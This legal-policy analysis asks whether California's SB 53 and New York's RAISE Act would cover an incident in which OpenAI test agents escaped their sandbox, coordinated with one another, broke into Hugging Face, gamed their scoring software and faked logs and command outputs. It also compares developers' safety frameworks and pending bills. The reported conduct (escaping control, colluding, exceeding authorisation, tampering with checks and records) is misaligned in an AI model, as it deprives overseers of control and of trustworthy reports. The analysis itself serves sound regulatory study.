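In July 2026 a large group of AI agents escaped OpenAI's control. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when some of them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The target had nothing to do with weapons, but no human had asked the agents to do this. That makes them self-directed agents, and it makes the case a good test of the definition and the reporting rules.

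### What OpenAI disclosed

Each agent's task was to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and were soon sharing ways to cheat. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring software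 worked so that they could trick it. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

The attack lasted about two and a half days. The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's analysis, reports that it involved roughly 17,600 automated actions. The agents ran commands on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, when the agents were already attacking OpenAI's network too. Its investigators linked the activity to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had got into four accounts on other online services.

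The attack injured nobody, and nothing published puts the losses anywhere near $1 billion.

### One attack, two categories

The attack easily fits the autonomous-conduct category because it was a cyberattack in the ordinary sense and nobody oversaw it. OpenAI's researchers had started the test and told the models to hack, but they did not choose Hugging Face as a target, and OpenAI says they did not know about the attack while it was happening. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says of the models, "They were not told to leave the building." In its written reasoning, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized".

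The intrusion also fits the control category. OpenAI writes that its models "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". "Evading" control seems to mean getting round it, even temporarily. An off switch is also of little use until the developer knows it is needed, which weakens a possible objection that the developer never lost the power to switch the models off and stopped them once it noticed.

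The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so it includes unreleased models such as the main one here. The control category is broader than the other one because it requires neither a cyberattack nor a crime. If an agent escaped from a test and overloaded a power grid by mistake, without attacking anything, only the control category would cover the damage.

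The July attack was not a catastrophe, but a developer assessing its models now has to consider whether similar agents could do the same thing to a hospital or a power grid, where the harm could be large enough to count as one.

### Why it may not have been reportable

Under both acts, the duty to report an incident depends on a separate list of four kinds of critical safety incident. One kind involves a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

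| Kind of incident | What it requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury | Does not qualify, because the attack injured nobody |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly does not qualify, because the losses were too small |
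| Loss of control | Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Does not qualify, again because the attack injured nobody |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

A single injury would have made the loss of control reportable. But if escaped agents destroyed $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone or deceiving their developer, the developer would not have to report it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, as saying that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

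The catastrophic-harm row is open to some argument because "harm" has no minimum of its own. A lawyer could say that a release which might have killed thousands, but killed 40, was a catastrophic risk materialising on a smaller scale. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) assumes that the harm must reach the full threshold. That is the more natural reading, because a risk of more than 50 casualties has not really materialised when there are only 40. A California court could still prefer the broader reading, because it must construe the act liberally. Even then, the Hugging Face attack would probably not qualify, since a break-in at a company that hosts datasets was never likely to kill anyone.

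### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The remaining provision, on deception, requires no injury or loss. Arnold and Llerena checked the attack against each part of it in July and found every part uncertain. Their answer to whether the law required a report was "arguably 'no'".

Their first doubt was whether the agents had deceived anybody, because no public evidence at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that some had. Agents had faked the recorded output of their own commands in more than 7% of the transcripts examined, and had also altered some activity logs. However, the fakes were trials that were easy to notice, and the investigators did not see agents successfully alter the source of the transcripts. Greenblatt adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mostly trying to fool the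 scoring software.

Deceiving software seems to count as using deceptive techniques "against the frontier developer", as the acts require, because a company sees what its models do largely through software. It is less clear whether a program that grades answers is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". A transcript is a better candidate, because staff rely on it to find out what an agent did. Most of the tampering failed, but that probably doesn't matter, since "to subvert" can describe a technique's purpose as well as its result.

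The provision excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes this to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading is better because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. The exclusion also applies only to deception, so a developer would have to report an escape that injured somebody even if it began in a safety test.

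Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest requirement to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk". Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible harm a little, and stealing test answers is far less serious than causing mass casualties. OpenAI weakened this argument somewhat in August, when it called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But under the acts, the deception itself has to demonstrate the increased risk, and most of the deception was aimed at getting a better test score. This is OpenAI's best argument for not reporting, and it seems good enough to make the question close, though a cautious developer would probably have reported the attack anyway by the end of August.

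California's officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. He said this more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about faked records. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is true, but it does not answer the question about deception.

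Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has introduced AB 1, which would extend reporting to incidents like this one. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether the attack met the existing threshold. That assessment fits the evidence better than Snow's answer.

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, wrote that the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure. He is probably right, because that version covered models that acted without a user's request, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but its case would have been weaker.

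### What the state can learn in other ways

The state could also have learned of the attack from the summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, because a hacking test inside the company is internal use. These summaries are confidential. The text that AGORA reproduces allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that permission does not mention the summaries. A summary also covers only what the developer chose to assess.

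California's attorney general has sued OpenAI under other laws. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced the lawsuit on 16 November. The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, which do not require the state to show a critical safety incident. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and states that the company recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI would not normally have had to report an escape unless it caused an injury or involved deception of the kind the acts describe.

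OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and one expert suggested that costly new rules might also hold back its competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not an agent that turned to weapons research on equipment it already had permission to use, because it would not have broken into anything.

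### A weapon that nobody asked for

Suppose a drug company sets an agent to look for a medicine, and the agent starts making a weapon that nobody at the company wants. It would be odd to call this assistance, because the agent is doing the whole job alone and has no one to assist. The case of the man who goes to bed is different because he still has a project for his agent to assist in.

The Hugging Face attack suggests a possible exception. The agents divided up the work, asked one another for help and sometimes waited for another agent's signal before continuing. An agent that designed part of a weapon for another to make would be giving it expert-level help, and the definition does not require the recipient to be human. The developer would reply that copies of the same model are one actor, and an actor can't assist itself. Neither act settles this, so it would be risky for a developer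 to rely on the assistance category for agents like these.

The other two categories cover most of the danger. An agent that releases the weapon knowing that people will die does something that would be murder if a human did it. If it first gets past limits on what it may do, the control category applies as well. That category would also cover a release that only ruined crops, which is not among the listed crimes.

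The control category would be less certain to apply if the drug company had given the agent full access to the laboratory, set no limits, and kept logs that nobody read. The agent would have gone far beyond its instructions, but it may not have evaded control, because there was nothing to get past. An employee who spends the afternoon on a private project has disobeyed the boss, but most of us would not say "evaded" unless the employee had hidden it. On this reading, a careless company would leave its agent less to evade, and the developer could use that carelessness to keep the risk out of the category. A court could avoid this result by treating the assigned task as a form of control. That stretches the word a little, but it fits the provision's purpose of covering models that nobody is directing.

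### Obeying the user and evading the developer

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so escaping the developer's control also meant escaping the user's. The man's agent has a developer that forbids weapons work and a user who demands it. If the agent does the work, has it evaded the control of its "frontier developer or user"?

The word "or" suggests that evading either the developer's control or the user's is enough. If the drafters had meant only models that nobody controls, they could have written "evading human control." A developer might still argue for that narrower reading, because the man controls this model. The drafters' finding about "loss of control" supports the argument a little, since an obedient agent does not sound like a malfunction. But the finding lists loss of control only as one example of a concern, and the definition names the developer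 separately.

A better argument for the developer is that the *model* has to do the evading. If the man gets the agent to ignore its safety training, he has got around the developer's safeguards, and the model has failed to resist him. Calling that evasion by the model would turn almost every misuse into a control problem, since most developers forbid weapons work. Little would then fall under the assistance category alone. A developer could also shrink the control category by forbidding less in its terms of use.

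The case changes if the agent acts against the developer's controls. Suppose the man tells it to finish the stage by morning, and it disguises its work so that the developer's monitoring will not flag it. The model has then evaded its developer, and it should make no difference that it was following the man's instructions. The control category applies whether or not he supervised the work. It also applies if the work was too routine to be expert-level, so it could fill the gap in coverage for the trained scientist who needs only a technician's labour. It could also cover a supervised cyberattack.

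Taken literally, "or user" could also mean that a model evades its user's control when it refuses the man's order or shuts itself down to avoid obeying it. This odd result is harmless in practice, because the definition still requires a risk that the model will contribute to mass harm, and refusing to make a weapon does not create that risk.

If the man runs a stolen copy of the model on his own machines, the developer has no control over that copy for it to evade. The provision on stolen weights would then require the developer to report the theft if it resulted in even one injury.

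### When someone stops the attempt

If the developer notices the man's project and blocks the agent before anyone releases the weapon, the attempt causes no injuries or losses, so three of the four kinds of incident do not apply. The developer would have to report the attempt only if the agent had deceived it.

If the agent had recorded the work as vaccine research to get it past the developer's monitoring, the attempt would probably be reportable. The question of increased catastrophic risk was difficult in the Hugging Face case but would be easy here, because disguising work on a weapon of mass destruction directly demonstrates that risk. It would not matter that the man had told the agent to lie, because the provision covers any model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The provision would not apply if the man did all the lying himself.

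So two equally dangerous attempts could have different results. If an agent openly completed most of a weapon, with its purpose visible in the logs, the developer would have nothing to report. The same would be true if a self-directed agent was stopped before it injured anyone, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes injury. If that agent was working inside the developer's own company, its attempt might at least appear in a later summary of risks from internal use. The summary would not cover the man's attempt, because he is an outside customer.

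The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not help much, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. It applies when "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". If the developer blocked the agent but the man still had the finished weapon in his garage, the rule might not require a call to the police. Any sensible company would call anyway, and neither act prevents it.

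Legislators seem to have expected the law to require more reports, since the Assembly committee's example of a report to the police involved a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Such a weapon would usually be detected before it hurt anyone, and the enacted text would then require a report only if the model had been deceptive. A court could give the committee's example some weight, but it would still have to find "harm" in a weapon that nobody has used.

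The limits also affect attacks that succeed. If the man's agent made the weapon on his instructions and he killed 40 people with it, nobody would have lost control of the model, and the number of deaths would be below the catastrophic threshold. Neither act would require the developer to report the attack unless a court accepted the broader reading of catastrophic harm or the agent had deceived its developer.

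## How developers' frameworks sort the same risks

A developer can address the man's agent in its own framework, however a court would interpret the word "assistance". Because developers set their own thresholds, they largely decide whether anyone checks if a model can carry out weapons work by itself.

### Sorting by subject

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under SB 53, on 28 May. Anthropic's equivalent is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it summarised shortly before SB 53 took effect. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April and covers similar ground, but is never labelled as Google's SB 53 framework. xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models, put its current framework into effect on 30 June.

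The table compares the four. It takes Anthropic's weapons thresholds from the company's separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the statutory categories? | No. Its headings are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and sabotage and loss of control | Partly. It puts the listed crimes under loss of control and gives cyberattacks their own heading | No. It separates misuse from misalignment and automated AI research | No. Its headings are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation |
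| Where does an agent doing weapons work for a human belong? | Presumably under CBRN weapons | Under CBRN weapons, explicitly in the top tier | Presumably under misuse, with no explicit mention | Under CBRN weapons, explicitly |
| What does the weapons threshold measure? | Help to a person, then replacement of top experts | Help to a novice, then help to an expert or completed work | Uplift to a person | The weapons section sets none |
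| Does it provide for tests of agents on weapons tasks? | The summary names no tests, but a system card has reported some | The top tier implies them, but the framework describes none | Only in general terms, through tests with added tools | It specifies agent tests for cyberattacks and loss of control, not for weapons |

Sorting risks by subject avoids the main difficulty in applying the law to the man's agent. Work on a weapon falls under weapons whether the model explains a step or carries it out, so nobody has to decide whether his supervision was meaningful. xAI applies extra safeguards when a user asks a model to act as "an agent or tool" for such work. OpenAI's CBRN heading covers "attacks or accidents", so it could include the vaccine laboratory's leak, which the assistance category leaves out.

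OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model as examples. That definition fits a self-directed agent, but not one that a criminal leaves alone to extort money from hospitals, because that agent is doing what it was told. The statute's autonomous-conduct category would cover the criminal's agent, so OpenAI's heading is narrower than the statute here.

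Google DeepMind defines misuse as harm done by "threat actors", but no threat actor is involved when a drug company's agent starts work on a weapon that nobody wants. The closest alternative is a misalignment threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their undermining human control. An agent that worked on the weapon openly, in a laboratory with no restrictions to evade, might show neither stealth nor situational awareness.

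The frameworks also have gaps for models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released, but to internal ones only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. SB 53 covers the risks of internal use in general and gives circumvention as one example. OpenAI never planned to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so under its framework the company might never have assessed that model for weapons work. Google DeepMind likewise requires misuse safeguards only for external releases, though its misalignment rules cover risky internal uses.

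### What the weapons thresholds measure

OpenAI sorts models into three CBRN tiers. A first-tier model offers little beyond public information, or slightly improves what experts can do. A second-tier model gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention".

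None of the other three frameworks is as explicit that a model might do the work itself. But the man's agent completed only one stage, far short of the full cycle. If he is a novice, the agent probably belongs in the second tier, although OpenAI's examples for that tier all concern information.

If the customer is a trained scientist who needs only a technician's labour, and the weapon is of a known kind, the agent's help might not qualify for more than the first tier. The same case falls outside the statute's assistance category, so OpenAI's tiers repeat the statute's gap. The gap matters less in practice because tiers apply to models, not to individual customers' projects. A model that could help novices would already be in the second tier, and its safeguards would apply to the scientist too, though they might not detect three hundred routine jobs.

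Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers skilled users better. It has separate scenarios for low-skilled and high-skilled groups, and the high-skilled scenarios include producing weapons equivalent to those already known. But these scenarios assume a well-resourced group, so they might still not cover a lone scientist.

A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds to the expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Finished work can provide uplift just as advice can, so the wording doesn't exclude the man's agent. But when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Google can make that argument under its own framework, but not under the public-information exclusion.

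Anthropic's wording has moved from models that help people towards models that do the work themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic described one threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons. A higher threshold once covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert support. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, a model now reaches that threshold by functionally substituting for world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon end to end. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

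This threshold resembles the best reading of "expert-level" in the statute but is much higher. An agent that replaced an ordinary specialist for one stage of work on a known weapon would give expert-level assistance under the acts but still fall well below this threshold.

### The ChatGPT agent decision

On 17 July 2025, before SB 53 became law, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and work through long tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI's voluntary policy at the time was its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities among others. OpenAI treated the agent as having High biological and chemical capability, the first time it had done so for any product. High meant meaningful help to a novice, as the second tier does now.

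OpenAI wrote in the product's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it had no definitive evidence the model could give a novice such help. It chose the rating as a precaution. The rating led to stronger safeguards, including training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automatically monitoring its use, and acting against accounts that broke the rules.

The decision shows only that OpenAI could not rule out that ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold for helping a person with weapons work. The threshold for doing the work itself was one level higher, at Critical, and OpenAI did not say that the model had reached it.

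For the man's agent, the precaution may still be more useful than an exact finding would have been. A developer that waits for proof may release the agent before it has any, whereas OpenAI's safeguards covered both advice and actions from the first day. OpenAI has kept this practice, and writes in its current framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

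OpenAI gave the same High rating for biology to the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August 2025 and to later models in that series, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first to be rated High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). None of these models was rated Critical for biology. Because High covers everything from a model that can only just coach a novice to one that can run most of a project, we can't tell much from the unchanged rating about how much more of the work the newer models can do.

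### Questions for weapons, tasks for hacking

The previous version of xAI's framework, dated 30 December 2025, is unusually specific about tests. xAI (2025) named three benchmarks for biological and chemical risks:

- The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical laboratory work, with questions from dozens of virologists.
- The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a set of multiple-choice questions, some of which also cover cybersecurity.
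- BioLP-bench gives the model a laboratory procedure with one mistake in it and asks the model to find it.

For hacking it also used Cybench, which sets agents 40 professional-level challenges.

A model could get full marks on all three weapons benchmarks without operating any instrument or design software. xAI thus chose questions to assess weapons risks and tasks to assess hacking, a split that the statute's wording encourages. The June 2026 version of its framework names no benchmarks but keeps the same split. It provides for testing agents on hacking and loss of control, but for weapons it mentions only "public and internal benchmarks".

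Written tests can overstate a model's practical help, as in Active Site's trial. They could also understate an agent's help, because an agent with the right tools might do more than its written answers show.

Some developers test for risks from models that work as agents or use tools. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported tests in which the model worked through long virology tasks as an agent. Meta assesses each model as part of a system, with the tools it is likely to have when deployed, and its list of capabilities that would enable an attack includes carrying out work with biological design tools. If Meta adds tools or agent software that materially increase a released model's dangerous capabilities, it may have to publish a new safety report. Google DeepMind tries to give models suitable tools and extra computing power during its tests. OpenAI treats any single test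 result as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since better tools may later let the same model do more.

The claim that developers already test for agentic weapons work is partly true. It is more accurate for some companies than others, and the commitments are mostly to a general method rather than to particular weapons tasks.

### Can company practice fill the gap?

One could argue that the statutory wording matters little because the frameworks already address weapons. No serious developer would ignore the man's agent because of a doubt about the word "assistance", and the law would then make the developer keep its promises. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, supports this general approach. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that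 changes faster than detailed rules can.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists failure to meet the framework requirements among the breaches that carry penalties, and one of those requirements is that developers follow their own frameworks. A promise to test agents on weapons tasks would therefore probably bind the developer even if a court held that such agents fit none of the three categories. The developer could reply that the promise went beyond catastrophic risk and so was never part of the framework the law requires, but this would be hard to argue if the promise sat in the same document as the others.

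The companies increasingly put their more ambitious promises in a document separate from the framework the law requires. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy" alongside the framework it wrote for SB 53. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements" and uses the *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. A company that broke a promise made only in the voluntary document would not breach its duty to follow the legal one, but a misleading statement about catastrophic risk would be unlawful wherever it appeared.

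Developers can also change the legal document. They must publish their reasons for a material change, but no official has to accept those reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in November 2025 that a company could discard a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy", which is slightly too strong given the requirement to publish reasons.

xAI's case supports the warning. Its December 2025 framework quoted SB 53's three categories in full and set limits a model had to meet before release. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. For loss of control, it had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test of whether models lie under pressure, which is a lenient limit. xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds. Six months later, the new framework's sections on weapons, loss of control and accepting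 risk contained no figures. They refer to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", in a sentence that also appears word for word in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier. OpenAI's framework then lists its tiers, but those sections of xAI's do not.

The December limit counted answers to questions, so it would not have covered much agentic work. But outsiders could have held the company to a specific number.

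Anthropic has revised its voluntary policy in a similar direction and explained the change more fully. It used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the third version of the policy, Anthropic says it moved away from this commitment because the overall risk depends on several companies. The reasoning is respectable, but anyone who had relied on the old commitment to make up for a gap in the law would no longer have it.

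Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the attorney general. For example, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance", and the public had no auditor's report to settle the dispute.

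*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on carrying out SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful. It describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they claim. As an account of the law's aim this is fair. But the report also concludes that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", so its disagreement with the advocates is largely about how soon verification will work. (One of its writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

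Other reviewers have found the frameworks themselves weak. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says that company frameworks "have weak teeth", and that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, welcomes the new lower thresholds and stronger security but says the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

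Based on these documents, company practice currently covers much of the gap, and covers the man's agent better than a trained scientist's. But this coverage is optional, which makes it a poor substitute for clear wording in the law. If the statutory definition doesn't include agents that carry out weapons work, a developer can drop them from its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. Dropping them would be illegal if the definition plainly included them.

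Clear wording would not guarantee good tests either, because SB 53 sets no minimum standard, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes. A framework could mention agents in one sentence, promise a multiple-choice test, and arguably comply. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make early on, so how much more the state should expect is still open.

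## Proposals to rewrite the definition, and who can clarify it

California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 to revise SB 53. The legislature could use the bill to state whether the definition of "catastrophic risk" covers agents that do weapons work. The bill would attach more duties to that term, but it may not settle what the term covers.

### What AB 1 would change

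AB 1 would cover more models and companies. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it lowers the computing threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25. The heaviest duties would fall on developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whereas SB 53 uses a revenue threshold. A laboratory that spends that much would therefore have those duties even if it had nothing to sell yet.

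Developers would have to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before releasing them or using them internally. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident.

The bill also adds a new kind of catastrophic risk, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This has little to do with the man's agent, which was not doing AI research.

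Neither the summary from Bauer-Kahan's office nor Mowshowitz's short description of the bill mentions changing or merging the assistance and autonomous-conduct categories. This is only weak evidence that the bill leaves them as they are, because a summary could easily omit a change of one or two words, and a change that small could matter a great deal here.

Mowshowitz discusses "dangerous capability" separately from catastrophic risk, which suggests that AB 1 brings back a term that legislators merged into "catastrophic risk" in 2025. A separate list of capabilities could help if it included the ability to complete a stage of a weapons project, because a developer would then have to consider that ability without first deciding whether the agent had "assisted" anyone. If the list only repeated the phrase "expert-level assistance", developers would still face that question.

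### The four situations if the categories stay the same

Under AB 1, an AI adviser would still fall under the assistance category, and the man's agent probably would too, whether or not he supervised it. But a court ruling that assistance means only advice would have greater consequences than it would now, because the developer could also skip AB 1's new assessment and release the agent without checking whether it can do weapons work. An embedded evaluator might well object, but the developer could reply that the risk was outside the definition.

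The bill would do more about self-directed agents. It would extend incident reporting to cases like the Hugging Face intrusion and cut the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have one hour to tell an authority. An incident in which a drug company's agent turned to weapons research and was stopped in time would probably become reportable.

The man's agent probably would not be covered if the new definition adds only loss of control, because the agent did what he asked. The one-hour rule might not apply to him either, since it also seems to cover only critical safety incidents.

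It would be odd to stop there, because state officials already worry about both dangers. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, cites "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" alongside agents that defeated companies' security protocols. Adding blocked weapons attempts to the definition would cover the first danger as well as the second.

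### Arguments over the definitions

Bauer-Kahan's office mainly argues that SB 53's unclear threshold for reporting incidents has left the public to rely on what companies choose to disclose. This is a good argument for a wider reporting rule, and it applies equally to blocked weapons attempts, which the office does not mention.

Mowshowitz endorses AB 1, expecting legislators to fix its "technical issues". The other early reactions he collects are mostly general praise, and the one specific worry is about another bill's limits on computing power. Opponents could repeat the Chamber of Progress's 2025 complaint that SB 53's definition was vague. They could also object that recursive self-improvement is a way of developing AI, not a harm. The present definition already covers evading control, which is not a harm in itself either, but only where mass casualties or huge losses could follow. The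 objection would be much stronger if AB 1 dropped that condition for self-improvement.

### Wording that would cover the work itself

The smallest useful amendment would extend the assistance category to cover a model "providing expert-level assistance in, or carrying out any part of," the creation or release of a CBRN weapon. The words "any part" matter because the man's agent completed only one stage. Legislators could instead add the weapons offences to the list of crimes, or return to the first version of the RAISE Act, which specified the result but not the model's role in it.

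| Amendment | The man's agent | Routine work for a trained scientist | An agent that nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "or carrying out any part of" | Covered, supervised or not | Covered, unless "expert-level" also limits the new words | Covered, because the work needs no recipient |
| Add weapons offences to the listed crimes | Covered if unsupervised; if supervised, the doubt about "assistance" remains | Covered only if unsupervised and aware of the purpose | Covered if it knows what it is making |
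| Name the creation or use of a weapon | Covered | Covered if the work contributed materially | Covered |

Adding the offences would work unevenly because New York's possession offences, unlike California's main weapons offence, require an intention to hurt someone. A New York court would also have to decide what it means for a model to possess anything. Either state's law might also fail to cover an agent deceived by the man's lie about a harmless product. The other two amendments avoid these problems because they don't depend on a crime.

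The difficult choice is whether to keep "expert-level" for work that an agent carries out. Developers can reasonably argue for keeping it, because almost any capable agent can copy readings into a table or book time on an instrument. Without the phrase, nearly every frontier model might count as a catastrophic risk, and the term "catastrophic risk" would no longer be useful for identifying the dangerous ones.

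The case for dropping it starts from the fact that human technicians can act as a safeguard. If a scientist hires three of them to help with a weapon, any of them may ask questions, refuse or call the police. An agent that does the same routine jobs removes that safeguard along with the labour costs, so it could add a good deal to the danger without doing anything difficult.

Dropping the phrase for completed work seems better, as long as the definition still requires a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer whose agent reliably refuses such work, or whose monitoring catches it, could still argue that the remaining risk is not material. The result-based wording would cover the same cases but give developers less idea of what to test.

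One risk of clarifying the definition is that if California added words about carrying out weapons work, a developer could argue that the old wording had never covered it. That argument would be most useful in New York and Illinois, which copied the old wording and might not copy the new. California's drafters could weaken the argument by stating that the amendment only confirms what the law already meant.

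### SB 27 and the administration's report

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on the same day as AB 1. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* describes the bill's transparency duties and limits on computing resources. Mowshowitz adds that the bill would cap the share of computing power developers use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The state could also limit how fast capabilities advance.

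These rules concern how quickly AI improves, not what a customer does with it. Slower progress might delay agents that can run a whole weapons project, but it would not change how the law treats an agent that can already do one stage.

SB 27 also addresses what counts as a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident, according to Mowshowitz's list of its contents. Neither White nor Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* mentions a change to the weapons wording. If both bills passed, their definitions would need to match. Otherwise an agent could create a catastrophic risk under one act but not the other, and a developer would have to assess it twice.

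Newsom's administration had published its own recommendations three weeks earlier in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations, which are baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and the power to cap recursive self-improvement. Rewriting the definition of "catastrophic risk" is not among them.

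Baseline standards could matter more for the man's agent than a new definition would. A standard requiring developers to test agents on stages of laboratory work would produce the evidence however "assistance" is defined, and it could stop a company from relying on multiple-choice questions alone. But the state would need legal authority to set such a standard, and if the statute tied that authority to catastrophic risk, the dispute over the definition would resume.

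California has passed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A developer could invite an outside organisation to test an agent on weapons tasks, but the organisation's interpretation of "assistance" would not bind anyone.

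### Who can clarify the present wording

The current wording will probably stay in force for at least another year. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, and Moses notes that a bill normally needs a two-thirds vote or some other special route to take effect sooner. If the governor signed AB 1 in 2027, it would ordinarily apply from January 2028.
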